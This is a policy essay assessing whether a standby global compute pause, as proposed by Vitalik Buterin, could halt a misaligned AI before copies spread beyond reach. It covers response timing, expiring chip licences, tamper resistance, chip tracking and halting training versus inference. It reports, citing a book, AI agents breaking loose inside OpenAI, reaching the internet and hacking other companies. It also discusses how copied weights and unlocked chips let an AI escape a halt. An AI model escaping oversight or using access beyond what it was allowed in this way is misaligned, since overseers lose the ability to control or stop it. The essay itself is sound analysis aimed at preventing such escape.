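# Whether a standby global compute pause could be triggered before misaligned AI becomes uncontainable

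## The proposal and its timing problem

A standby compute pause is a mechanism for switching off most of the world's industrial AI computing for a year or two. Governments or international bodies would build it in advance and use it only if AI systems began to escape human control. Vitalik Buterin, a programmer who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed such a mechanism in January 2025 as a last resort to buy humanity some time. It could do so only if people noticed the danger, decided to act, and switched off the machines before the AI spread to computers that the pause does not cover.

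"Compute" means processing power, which people count in chips or in arithmetic operations (FLOP). AI developers use it for training, which produces a model, and for inference, which runs the finished model. Training a frontier model (one at or near the highest capability anyone has reached) takes a very large cluster of chips that is hard to hide, but each running copy needs far fewer chips. Training produces a file of numbers, called the model's weights, and anyone who has the file and enough chips can run the model. A late pause is difficult mostly because a trained model can be copied by file transfer and run on much less hardware than it took to train.

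Developers train a model and then observe its behavior rather than writing its goals line by line, so they can end up with a misaligned system, one that pursues goals they did not intend. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) gives the view of researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about AI. They think a superintelligence (an AI well beyond humans in every capacity) would very likely pursue the wrong goals, and they expect human extinction if anyone builds one with today's methods. Someone much less certain of this could still want a way to pause AI. Misalignment is different from loss of control, because operators may still be able to switch off a misaligned model. Loss of control begins when human oversight no longer adequately constrains an autonomous, general-purpose AI.

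### What Buterin proposed

The pause is an unexpected proposal from Buterin. In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin (2023) argued that the direction of technology matters as well as its speed, and that the profit motive alone will not lead to the right direction. He called for defensive accelerationism, or d/acc, which means speeding up technologies that help people protect themselves, such as vaccines, clean indoor air and secure software, without giving more power to a central authority.

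People who hold this view tend to distrust slowdowns. In *Vitalik's new article*, a republished translation of his essay "d/acc: one year later", Buterin (2025) argues that growth does enormous good and that a slowdown is unstable outside a totalitarian world, because whoever cheats most gets ahead. He acknowledges that nuclear non-proliferation has worked so far but doubts that such strategies can work forever.

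People in AI safety objected that the world could concentrate on building defences if it had fifty years. But general AI might be three years away, they said, and superintelligence another three after that, in which case somebody would also have to slow the dangerous technology down. This objection led him to ask which regulation he would support if the risk were very high and the timeline as short as five years.

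Buterin first proposed making people legally liable for harm done by their AI. He would start with users, extend liability to the companies that deploy and develop AI, and perhaps include the owners of hijacked machines, so that everyone has a reason to secure their own. He likes liability because it does not depend on guessing how AI will be built. California's SB-1047, a 2024 bill on safety testing, did depend on such a guess. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, but the Chinese company DeepSeek then trained a strong model for about $6 million, and other developers moved their spending from training to inference. Liability would still leave a large gap, because lawsuits cannot restrain militaries, which Buterin thinks are the most likely to cause a superintelligence catastrophe.

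Buterin offers the pause as a second option, which he would go for if he "was convinced that we need something more 'muscular' than liability rules", as Bitcoinist quotes him. It would be a global "soft pause" button on industrial-scale hardware. Windows Central's *Vitalik Buterin proposes a "global soft pause button"* quotes him as saying that the button should be able to cut the world's available compute "by ~90-99% for 1-2 years at a critical period". In the same text, he says a year of "wartime mode" could easily be worth "a hundred years of work under conditions of complacency". He gives no calculation for the hundred years, and the figure is best read as rhetoric.

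The pause is soft because it spares laptops and other consumer hardware, and because it leaves between a tenth and a hundredth of compute running. It would therefore not require putting surveillance chips in home computers or coercing small countries. Anyone running AI, including the AI itself, would have ten to a hundred times less compute, and Buterin argues that a reduction of that size could decide a fast contest between a runaway superintelligence and the humans trying to stop it. His preferred version puts a lock in each industrial AI chip that international bodies must renew every week, for all chips or for none, so that an army could not quietly get an exemption. If limits are needed, Buterin would rather they apply to everyone. He contrasts this with the plan of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who wanted the United States to win a decisive lead and then force China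 to accept limits.

Buterin calls both liability and the button stopgaps, since whatever a supercomputer can do today a laptop can probably do five years later. When a commenter called the plan naive without military enforcement, he agreed that the task was daunting and answered, as Coinlive reports, that nearly every proposal for dealing with strong AI is difficult. That is fair, but some difficulties leave more time for correction than others. Buterin specifies how deep the cut should go and how long it should last, but not how quickly it has to start. Years of diplomacy might fix a treaty that is hard to negotiate, but if the button turns out to be too slow, people will learn this during the emergency, when they can no longer fix it.

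### When a system becomes uncontainable

The pause would have to be triggered before a misaligned AI system becomes uncontainable, which here means that copies of it are running, and can keep running, on hardware that no available halt would reach.

Whether a system is uncontainable under this definition depends on how far the halt reaches, not on the system's intelligence or goals. If only one government can shut down its data centres, a copy on a rented server abroad is out of reach, but a mechanism that worked on every industrial chip in the world could stop it. The copy must also be able to "keep running", so one that lasts only an afternoon, until someone stops paying the server bill, does not count. Because the soft pause deliberately exempts consumer hardware, a dangerous model small enough to run on gaming computers could run outside the pause as soon as its weights leaked.

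What a halt has to accomplish depends on how far AI development has gone. If nobody has yet built a dangerous model, the halt only has to keep people from training one. There are no copies to track down, and large clusters are hard to hide. The difficulty is political, because leaders would be asking the world to give up an enormously valuable resource based on a forecast.

Suppose instead that a dangerous model exists, but every copy runs in data centres that the authorities know about. A standby pause fits this case best. Switching off those data centres stops the model and whatever it is doing elsewhere over the internet. Even an agent that has broken into another company's servers can be stopped this way if its weights remain on its developer's chips. But this situation can end without anyone knowing, because a thief or the model itself can copy the weights out while the data centre keeps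 running as before.

Once copies of a misaligned AI are running elsewhere, the people enforcing the halt have to find them or shut down everything they could be running on. That may still be possible, for example if the copies are on a large cloud provider that obeys the order. But one surviving file is enough to restart the AI, and shutting down 99% of chips would still leave 1% to run it on.

A halt becomes less likely to work as the evidence for ordering one grows. Before a dangerous model exists, the case for a halt rests only on argument. By the time copies of the model are appearing on third parties' servers, nobody needs convincing, but a halt may no longer work.

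### The timing test

Two quantities decide the matter. The response time is the time people take to notice the danger, plus the time they take to decide on a halt, plus the time they take to carry it out. The time available runs from the first detectable sign of danger to the point at which the system is uncontainable. The pause works only if

noticing + deciding + carrying out < time available.

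The time available to trigger a pause starts running when a warning sign becomes detectable, even if nobody is looking for it. If a warning sits unread in a log file for two weeks, there are two fewer weeks left to trigger the pause.

In an invented example, thirty days pass between the first detectable sign and the day the system becomes uncontainable. Good monitoring catches the sign in four days. Governments then take forty days to agree to a halt. Because the chips run on a weekly permission, the halt takes up to seven more days to take effect, while the last permission runs out.

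| Invented case, with 30 days available | Noticing | Deciding | Carrying out | Response time | In time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 4 days | 40 days | 7 days | 51 days | No |
| Perfect monitoring, instant shutdown | 0 days | 40 days | 0 days | 40 days | No |
| Quicker decision, nothing else changed | 4 days | 15 days | 7 days | 26 days | Yes |

The middle row is the one to look at. Engineers could spend a decade perfecting the sensors and the switches, bring both delays down to nothing, and still lose by ten days. Speed in two steps does not make up for a third step that takes longer than the whole time available. (The sum is slightly pessimistic, since officials can draft the shutdown order while their ministers are still arguing. Agreeing beforehand on what would trigger a halt saves much more, because it moves the arguing to before the clock starts.)

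Real events suggest that the first step can be slow too. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026) reports that AI agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May 2026, soon got onto the internet, and were hacking other companies by July. OpenAI disclosed the problem at the end of July, and in August outsiders learned that it had been much worse than the first announcements implied. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares (So8res) are not neutral, since they have written a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone, and a company's staff can know of a problem well before they publish it. But a global halt would need the agreement of people outside the company, who can act only on what they are told. If they had depended on OpenAI's announcement, they would have waited two months or more before they had anything to decide.

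Nobody knows how much time there would be in a real emergency. It depends on the AI's abilities, how well its developer guards the weights, and how many chips the halt can reach. There might be years, or no time at all if the first detectable sign is a copy already running somewhere the halt can't reach. A late cut would still help, since copies with less compute can do less, and Buterin's point about a factor of ten to a hundred would still apply. But people would then face an AI that was weakened but still running, which is much worse than having switched it off.

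### A pause in reserve or a pause now

All this assumes that the world waits. Plenty of people think it should not.

According to Davidson (2025), in *Bernie Sanders endorses data center moratorium*, the Vermont senator called for a national moratorium on building data centres in December 2025, and was probably the first member of Congress to do so. Vitalik Buterin replied on X on 17 December, in a post partly reproduced by Brenda (2026) in *Vitalik*. He wrote "slowdown gud" and welcomed a discussion that would separate giant clusters from consumer hardware, but he thought that builders could easily get round a moratorium and that "the more useful thing" was a pause button for "a future more critical moment". Basu (2025), in *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders’ Call To Pause AI*, adds that he saw limits on the largest facilities as a safer way to slow AI that need not hold back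 smaller projects.

Buterin has a point on the timing test. A ban on new data centres leaves existing ones running, so it does nothing about a dangerous model already inside one of them. But a ban can slow the growth of compute, which might delay the arrival of such a model, and a pause button cannot do that before anyone presses it.

In March 2026 Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill that would enact "a reasonable pause to the development of AI", according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders). "Pause" here could mean a moratorium on data centres or a halt to the technology itself. *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (Axios, 2026) reports that Ocasio-Cortez's chief of staff, when asked about Sanders's idea of halting the technology, pointed to her data-centre bill and declined to comment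 on the rest.

Writers on AI risk usually defend stopping early by arguing that the stakes are lopsided. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, holds that the harm from stopping AI too much is minuscule compared with the harm from stopping it too little, and that a world that paused would be unlikely to forget to start again. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends a smaller first step, in which one leading company stops its own frontier training and resumes if the others do not follow. The blogger Scott Alexander opposes a campaign for companies to stop on their own but still supports a global pause, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*.

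Buterin is the best-known advocate of holding the pause in reserve. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, distinguishes two abilities. "Capability restraint" is the ability to hold AI development back when safety requires it, and "risk evaluation" is the ability to tell how dangerous a given development is. A standby pause is a form of capability restraint, but knowing when to trigger it would require good risk evaluation.

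In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Buterin (2026) has since criticised a strategy that Alexander wants to keep open, in which safety-minded companies race ahead, pause among themselves right at the critical point, and release a safe AI just before their rivals catch up. He objects on moral grounds that anybody who believes they are the good guys can reason this way, and that the world goes badly if everybody does. His own button would at least bind the rivals too, but like the strategy he criticises, it waits for a critical point and depends on people recognising that point when they reach it.

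Coinlive reports Buterin as saying that delaying human-level AI by four years would be worthwhile but delaying it by four hundred would be unacceptable. Grace would probably not object to the four years. The disagreement that matters for a standby pause is over how much warning there will be before a system becomes uncontainable. Someone who expects clear signs months ahead can reasonably keep the pause in reserve and enjoy the benefits of AI in the meantime, while someone who expects only days of warning, or none, should want to stop before the dangerous model exists. Both approaches require someone to know where the chips are and be able to stop them, because a ban on large training runs also needs enforcing.

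## Building the mechanism in advance

A government can already order a company to switch off its data centre. Buterin would rather build the shutdown mechanism into the chip, because he expects any shutdown imposed by law to leave room for exemptions, especially for militaries. Specialists use the term "hardware-enabled mechanism" for a chip feature that reports on or limits the chip's use.

The idea predates Buterin's essay. In 2024 Aarne, Fist and Withers proposed putting a small security module on each AI chip in *Secure, Governable Chips*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The module would block the chip from working without up-to-date firmware (the low-level software that controls a device) and, where the rules required one, a valid operating licence. Buterin's button is one way to issue that licence.

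### A licence that expires

The lock depends on digital signatures. Only someone with a secret key can produce a signature, but anyone with the matching public key can check it. The manufacturer stores the public keys of the licensing bodies in a secure part of the chip. Each week those bodies sign and publish a short message that names the week. The data centre's operator downloads the message and passes it to the chips. Each chip checks the signatures, and a valid set lets it run for another week. If no new message has arrived when the week ends, the chip stops calculating or runs very slowly.

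*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance: Building the Pause Button* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes a closely related mechanism called offline licensing. The paper sets out a system for stopping training runs above a chosen size. One of its writers works for the campaign group PauseAI. In the main version of offline licensing, a licence lets a chip perform a set number of arithmetic operations, after which the owner needs a new one. The licence can arrive on a physical device, so the scheme also works in buildings with no internet connection. The paper cites Intel as a precedent, because the company can remotely activate extra features on some of its server processors.

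For a pause, an expiry date works better than a budget, because owners who leave chips idle could save their unused budget and run the chips during the pause. Dates have a similar weakness if the chip has no reliable clock. Suppose a chip only counts its own running hours and accepts any licence newer than the last one it used. Its owner could leave it switched off for a year, save the 52 weekly licences published that year, and use them one at a time during the pause. So the chip needs a clock that keeps running with the power off and that its owner cannot turn back.

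### One signature for every chip

In *d/acc* (2025), Buterin asks for three signatures every week, all of them required, from major international bodies, at least one of which has no military ties. He wants the signatures to be "device-independent". The signed message names the week but no particular chip, so a message that works for one chip works for all.

This makes the design all-or-nothing. If the three bodies sign a licence so that an army can keep its cluster running, anyone who gets hold of that licence can use it to run their own chips. The bodies might try to give the army the licence in secret. To prevent this, Buterin suggests an optional check in which the chip also requires a zero-knowledge proof (which reveals nothing beyond the fact it proves) that the signatures had appeared on a blockchain, a public record that nobody can edit unnoticed. A secret licence would then not work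 even on the army's chips.

By contrast, Al Ramiah and colleagues want a licensing authority that could refuse renewal to a single chip because somebody had moved it to a prohibited country or because its owner was on a blacklist. This is more useful in ordinary times, since a regulator could act against one offender without disturbing anyone else. But the authority could also keep renewing licenses for selected chips during a pause, so it could exempt the army.

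Under Buterin's version, officials worried about a single model at a single company could not stop that company's chips alone. They would also have to stop the chips that hospitals and banks rely on, so they would probably hesitate longer. Buterin does not discuss this drawback. Officials could not choose between a 90% cut and a 99% cut when they triggered the pause, either. Every chip with the lock would stop, so the size of the cut would depend on how much of the world's compute had the lock by then.

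### Lapse or command

Engineers could instead build a chip that runs indefinitely and stops only when it receives a signed command. The command would take effect within seconds, but an operator who wants to carry on could block it, and so could an AI that has gained control of the data centre's network. With an expiring licence, blocking messages only makes the chip stop sooner. The licence would also stop chips in a warehouse that no inspector knows about, provided nobody had broken the lock.

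With weekly signatures, the chips run for almost seven more days if officials decide on a halt an hour after the signatures go out. Daily signatures would cut this delay to a day at most, but a day-long problem at one of the signing bodies would accidentally stop the world's AI computing.

How often might that happen? Suppose, purely for illustration, that each of the three bodies fails to sign on time in one week out of a thousand. All three signatures are necessary, so the chance of an accidental halt is about three in a thousand each week, or one halt every six years or so. If any two signatures were enough, an accident would need two failures in the same week, and with independent failures that would happen about once in 6,000 years. But under a two-out-of-three rule a single body that saw danger could no longer stop the chips by itself, and a thief would need to steal two keys instead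 of three. (Who should hold the keys, and how they might abuse them, is a question about authority more than engineering.)

Small lapses of this kind have caused large failures. In December 2018, millions of customers of the British mobile network O2 lost their data service, and Ericsson, which supplied the equipment, blamed an expired software certificate. Buterin writes that having the ability to pause "would cause little harm to developers" until somebody used it. That is true only if accidental halts are very rare or very short. A grace period or publishing signatures several weeks ahead would help, but each extra week would also let the chips run a week longer after a real decision to stop.

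Stolen keys cause the opposite failure, because a thief with all three could keep issuing valid licences throughout the pause. The bodies would then have to replace the keys in every chip, so the chips need a way to accept new ones. Anyone who gained control of that update route could take over the whole system without stealing any of the original keys.

### Protecting the lock

A chip's owner can attack it in private for years with any tool available, so a lock on the chip has to withstand far more than an ordinary password does. Al Ramiah and colleagues rate the tamper resistance of firmware-based offline licensing as low, because well-funded attackers could alter the firmware or forge licences. They also think engineers could roll it out within a year as an update to chips already in use.

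Their stronger option is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. The manufacturer seals each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a small supervising processor, which monitors every instruction and data transfer. Opening the enclosure could permanently disable the chip. The supervising processors could also attach a "receipt" to each intermediate result, recording the computation used to produce it. An inspector could then add up the receipts to find how much compute went into a finished model. Without receipts or a similar link between machines, a developer could split one forbidden training run into many small ones, each under the limit. The processor and enclosure would have an open design so that rival states could check them for hidden weaknesses. In September 2025, Al Ramiah and colleagues called flexHEGs conceptual and expected them to need several years of research.

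Other proposed hardware features might make a pause easier, although they would not stop a chip. One is model locking, in which chips encrypt a model's weights during training so that a stolen copy would not run elsewhere without a key. That could give people more time before a system becomes uncontainable, but it would not restrain the developer who trained the model. Estimates of the research time needed range from one to five years. Another approach limits how fast chips can exchange data, so that nobody can join thousands of them into one training cluster. This looks less promising than it once did, because researchers at DeepMind have shown that large-scale training can work with about a hundredth of the bandwidth it used to need.

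Location checks are closer to ordinary engineering. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back, and the server measures the delay. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes a millisecond, the chip must be within 100 kilometres. An owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it seem nearer. Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, notes that developers have already demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) estimates that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to show which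 country a chip is in, but not which building in a region full of data centres.

### What has to surround the chips

The usefulness of a lock depends on officials knowing which chips have it. If they believe that 95% of the world's AI compute is under licence and the true figure is 70%, they won't discover the error until the emergency. Buterin expects random inspections to verify his scheme, but inspectors need a complete list of chips to draw a random sample.

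Al Ramiah and colleagues propose starting the list at the factory. Chipmakers would register their plants with an international body and report how many chips they made, of what kind, and who bought them. Each chip would get a cryptographic identifier at manufacture, and a central database would record its declared use and every later change of owner or location. Inspectors would compare these entries with factory logs, customs papers and the purchases of the big cloud companies, and software would flag any chip that was registered to one laboratory but began reporting from another region. To guard against secret factories, the same body would track the machines and materials that advanced chipmaking needs, such as extreme-ultraviolet lithography systems. Al Ramiah and colleagues model the scheme on nuclear inspection but admit that chips are harder to follow than most regulated goods, because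 factories make millions every year, the chips are easy to carry, and most of their uses are harmless.

Fewer sites would make all of this easier. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) lists consolidating AI chips into a small number of secure, declared data centres among the measures a halt might need. The paper, by three researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, grades how ready the technology is for each of 35 measures. "High" means that no technological hurdle remains, "medium" that real-world use would take significant effort, and "low" that not even a working prototype exists.

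| Measure | Readiness in mid-2025, according to Barnett and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Tracking chip shipments through makers and distributors | High |
| Inspecting data centres periodically | High |
| Restricting chip use at the level of the data centre | High |
| Moving chips into a few declared data centres | Medium |
| Checking a chip's location through its own hardware | Low |
| Restricting a chip's use through its own hardware | Low |
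| Verifying that new chips contain the mechanism as specified | Low |

The parts with low grades are the ones Buterin's button requires. Most of the high grades go to paperwork, inspectors and switches in buildings. A high grade means only that the technology is ready, and someone still has to hire the inspectors and get them access to the sites.

Barnett and colleagues also describe a plan for a world that fails to prepare, which they call "Last-minute Wake-up". World leaders take no serious steps until AI is very advanced and has already done substantial harm. They first shut down the data centres that run the dangerous system, then set up worldwide monitoring of compute. Depending on how good verification has become by then, the monitors either switch off AI chips or allow only workloads they can check. Governments also ban research into more efficient algorithms and restrict the release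 of powerful models, because such algorithms and models would let people do more with any chips that escaped control.

Even this plan depends on work done beforehand, because authorities cannot shut down or inspect chips they cannot find. Barnett and colleagues are right to want international tracking to begin soon, since it gets harder the longer governments wait. A registry that starts today can record new chips as they leave the factory, but somebody has to hunt for the ones that have already been resold two or three times.

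### What exists in late 2026

The most concrete progress has been in locating chips, which is done to enforce export controls. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, and smugglers get round the restrictions. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, announced that it would require cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips to use a tool called Fleet Intelligence. The tool lets customers prove the identity and location of their chips to American auditors. It uses server data and communication delays, as EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) explains, and Nvidia says it covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips. By comparison, *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took over 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025.

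So the low grade that Barnett and colleagues gave to location checks in 2025 is out of date. Nvidia's announcement gives no reason to raise their low grade for restricting a chip's use, because it includes nothing that would let anyone stop a chip.

In 2025 Bill Foster, a Democratic US congressman who had designed chips as a scientist, told Reuters he was planning a bill under which regulators would require chips to be tracked and keep unlicensed ones from booting up. The second measure is very close to an operating licence. The bill he then co-sponsored, the Chip Security Act of May 2025, focuses on chips' location. A House committee approved it 42–0, according to Legis1, and by November 2026 Congress was negotiating whether to include it in the annual defence bill.

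The current text of the Chip Security Act avoids requiring a pause mechanism. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill, says the law may not be read as requiring a mechanism that hinders a chip's functioning, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, adds that the draft puts off more intrusive tools, such as slowing chips down remotely, until after a feasibility study. This made tactical sense for the bill's supporters, because Nvidia's slogan is "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware.", and a bill that asked only for chips' location was much harder to oppose on those grounds.

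The bill's inspections would not be very demanding either. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, notes that the version the committee passed in March 2026 allows "periodic" audits, which need not be random or at short notice, so a dishonest owner could move chips before the auditors came. Audits are also only one of several options from which the Commerce Department would choose. The committee's version gives the department a year to bring in its requirements, up from 180 days in the first version. Rehman disclaims any legal expertise, but the point about surprise is sound. It matters more for a pause than for export control, because somebody hiding chips from a global halt would have much more to gain from a warning.

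Chipmakers' public statements are a poor guide to what they could build. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Nvidia's own representatives had apparently told Foster in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) summarises the MIT Technology Review interview in which he gave this account. Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. Two weeks later, the company made its own tracking tool compulsory for some customers. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026), citing Bloomberg, describes this as a shift from the company's past opposition to tighter controls. Nvidia's chief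 executive was due before Congress the day after the announcement, and lawmakers wanted answers about advanced chips that had reached China. Such political pressure might one day produce a licence requirement too, but so far it has produced only location checks.

### The chips already in use

Even if a government coalition agreed on a design tomorrow and every new AI chip had the lock from some date onward, the chips already in data centres would still lack it. How long would it take before the button could cut compute by 90%?

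Call the total compute on the starting date 1, and let it grow *g*-fold each year. After *t* years the total is *g*^*t*. If owners keep all their old chips running, the part without the lock is still 1, so the share with the lock is

1 − *g*^(−*t*).

With *g* = 3, this share reaches 90% after about 2.1 years and 99% after about 4.2. Barnett and colleagues quote two forecasts, from 2024 and 2025. In one, AI compute grows tenfold in two years, which makes *g* about 3.16. In the other, which draws partly on the research group Epoch AI, it grows a hundredfold by 2030, which makes *g* about 2.5 counting from 2025.

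| Yearly growth in compute | 90% of compute has the lock after | 99% after |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 5.7 years | 11.4 years |
| 2.5-fold (hundredfold in five years) | 2.5 years | 5.0 years |
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 3.16-fold (tenfold in two years) | 2.0 years | 4.0 years |

Fast growth in the number of chips helps the lock spread, because new chips that have it soon outnumber old ones that don't. A ban on new data centres would slow that spread, and so would the moratorium on chip production that Barnett and colleagues offer as another plan. However, a world that had stopped making AI chips would also have less need for a standby pause.

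The timeline depends more on the other assumptions than on the growth rate. Scrapping old chips would shorten it slightly. If owners retired 15% of the old compute each year, the lock would cover 90% of all compute after 1.8 years instead of 2.1. Incomplete participation matters far more. If 5% of new compute came from factories that left the lock out, reaching 90% would take 2.7 years, and coverage would never reach 99%. If more than 10% came from such factories, the button could never deliver even the smaller of Buterin's cuts.

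All these periods start when the first locked chips ship, so the design time must be added. If "several years" of research on flexHEGs means three, and work starts now, the first chips will ship at the end of 2029. With threefold growth, coverage would reach 90% in early 2032 and 99% in early 2034. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite a forecast that AI laboratories could cross critical danger thresholds as early as 2027 or 2028.

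Compute is also growing so fast that, in the example, a 90% cut would undo only about two years of growth. The only chips left running would be those already in use when the first locked chips shipped. Triggering the pause in early 2032 would therefore return the world to the compute it had at the end of 2029, which would still be much more than it has now, and researchers would have had two more years to learn to do more with it. Buterin is right that a tenfold cut could matter in a fast contest with an AI that needs its computers at that moment, but it would not by itself make it impossible to train or run a dangerous model.

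A firmware update could avoid the wait for new chips, since it can reach chips that are already in use. If Al Ramiah and colleagues are right that this could happen within a year, most of the world's AI chips might have some sort of expiring licence long before any flexHEG left a factory. But many owners would have to agree to install it, and those most determined to keep computing would be the most likely to refuse it or remove it. A weak lock would mostly stop people who would have obeyed an order anyway. It would stop them all in the same week, which is useful when time is short, but an army could still escape it, and Buterin wanted the chip to prevent that.

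## Choosing between halting training and halting deployed models

A lock like Buterin's stops a chip whatever it is computing. Governments that work through developers and data-centre operators can be more selective. They could forbid new training runs but let people keep using existing models, or they could shut those models down too.

A halt on training keeps developers from making a more capable model, but the models they have already trained keep running, including unreleased ones that companies use internally. If one of those is dangerous, the halt does not stop it. A halt on deployed models stops the running copies and every service built on them, but the weights stay on a disk, and somebody could load them again. An order that covered only what companies sell would miss the internal copies, which outsiders may not know about. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research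 Priorities* (2026) lists ways of making authorities aware of internal deployments as a research need.

### Why Barnett would stop training first

In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett (2026) makes the fullest argument for concentrating on training. Barnett, who also worked on the 2025 readiness grades, asks how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI before they decide to use that ability.

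He estimates that training a frontier model takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips, while running it takes a single cluster of only a few chips. Policing every small cluster would be a much bigger job than policing the large ones.

Deleting a dangerous model would not solve this, because nobody knows how to prove the deletion. The weights of the top open models take up about a terabyte and fit on a portable drive. Ordinary training puts copies on many chips and saves snapshots of the weights. Even with tamper-proof logs, somebody might extract the weights by measuring a side effect of the computation, such as a chip's power use, and this would be much easier for the developer than for an outsider. So even a government that had destroyed every copy could not convince a rival that it had, and the rival would have a reason to keep its own.

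Barnett therefore wants to keep anyone from training such a model. Under the regime he describes, governments ban training runs above a set size but still allow inference on existing models. Once someone has trained a dangerous model, governments also have to monitor inference and control even small clusters, which he thinks may be prohibitively difficult.

He lists fifteen ways governments could lose the option of restraint, sorts them into four groups, and rates how hard each would be to undo.

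| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of hardware | – | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new chip production | Owners defeating the monitoring |
| Limits on training | Better algorithms; new methods, including longer "thinking" by finished models | Training across many small sites; failed restrictions on research | – |
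| Dangerous models | Training one; releasing one; releasing one that can operate by itself | – | – |
| Politics | – | Society's dependence on AI; geopolitical changes | Influence of AI companies; refusal of inspections; weak deterrence |

The ratings are Barnett's judgement, and he offers no measurements behind them. The row on dangerous models is the easiest to defend, because it follows from the fact that files can be copied. It is also where most of the other failures lead. By Barnett's own chart, eight of the other fourteen could directly cause somebody to train a dangerous model. (Better algorithms are a slower threat, and matter mainly for how long a pause can last.)

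Barnett adds that nobody can say in advance where the points of no return are, so he advises governments to act early. For now, he asks them for measures short of a halt: tracking chips, keeping chipmaking concentrated in a few places, paying for research on monitoring, requiring developers to report capabilities and incidents, and starting talks between the United States and China.

### Where training and inference run together

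Barnett says the sharp distinction between training and inference reflects how developers build AI today and might blur. The distinction has already blurred in some places.

Developers use reinforcement learning to teach models to reason and work with tools. The model uses inference to attempt a task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to make the better attempts more likely.

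The share of training arithmetic that goes to inference depends on how many of the model's attempts the developer trains on. As a rule of thumb, generating one token (a word or part of a word) takes about two arithmetic operations for each number in the model's weights, and learning from one token takes about six. Suppose a model makes 64 attempts at each problem and the developer trains on the eight most useful. Generation then takes 64 × 2 = 128 units of arithmetic and learning takes 8 × 6 = 48, so inference is 73% of the total. If the developer trained on all 64 attempts, inference would be 25%. In both cases, inference would take a larger share of the chips' time than of the arithmetic, because chips that generate text spend much of their time waiting for data from memory.

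A rule that bans training but allows inference could leave much of the computation in reinforcement learning legal, because the model generates its attempts at tasks through inference. A developer could generate these attempts on chips that seem to be serving customers, then update the weights on far fewer chips, perhaps somewhere else.

Small amounts of training can matter as well. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites a UK AI Security Institute finding that a few dozen training examples and a few minutes are enough to remove the safeguards from open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Limits on large training runs would not catch this. The paper concludes that governments should monitor the computers people use to modify and run models, and focus less on who has the weights. Such monitoring helps with large operations, but a job that takes a few minutes would be hard to detect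 on any computer.

Models that can automate AI research pose a bigger problem. Barnett calls a model "catastrophically dangerous" if it could directly cause a catastrophe, substantially help somebody build a model that could, or be modified to do either. He worries especially about models that can automate research because they could rapidly improve algorithms through inference alone. A ban on large training runs would leave thousands of copies of such a model working on how to train its successor with less compute.

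Developers already use AI heavily in their own work. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), an analysts' note for investors, reports that Anthropic merges more than 80% of its production code through its model Claude, and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes OpenAI's internal spending on AI coding as soaring. Production code is mostly not research, so neither fact shows that these models meet Barnett's definition. But his plan allows inference to continue only because he thinks existing models don't meet that definition, and he says nobody can yet measure where its threshold lies.

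Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, doubts that running large numbers of agents in parallel will greatly increase what AI can do. If he is right, leaving inference running is less dangerous than Barnett fears, but cutting the number of copies also weakens an AI less than Buterin hopes, because the last 90% of the copies add little.

An inspector could try to tell training from inference by looking at network traffic. During training, chips constantly exchange updates with one another and rewrite the weights, whereas during inference they read fixed weights and send out mostly text. Reinforcement learning makes this harder because chips doing inference also receive new weights periodically. A more reliable test would check that the weights on each chip match an approved file and don't change. Barnett cites early work on verifying that chips run only approved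 models.

He thinks such mechanisms still have to get beyond prototypes and demonstrations, and they would have to withstand attacks by states. If rivals don't trust the mechanisms, he sees two options: states could let inspectors see everything their chips run, or they could power the chips off and let the rivals' inspectors confirm it. A government halting training at home can send officials to read the logs and question the staff. Between governments that distrust each other, a halt on training may become a halt on everything the chips run, because inspectors can easily confirm only that the chips are off.

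### How developers divide their compute

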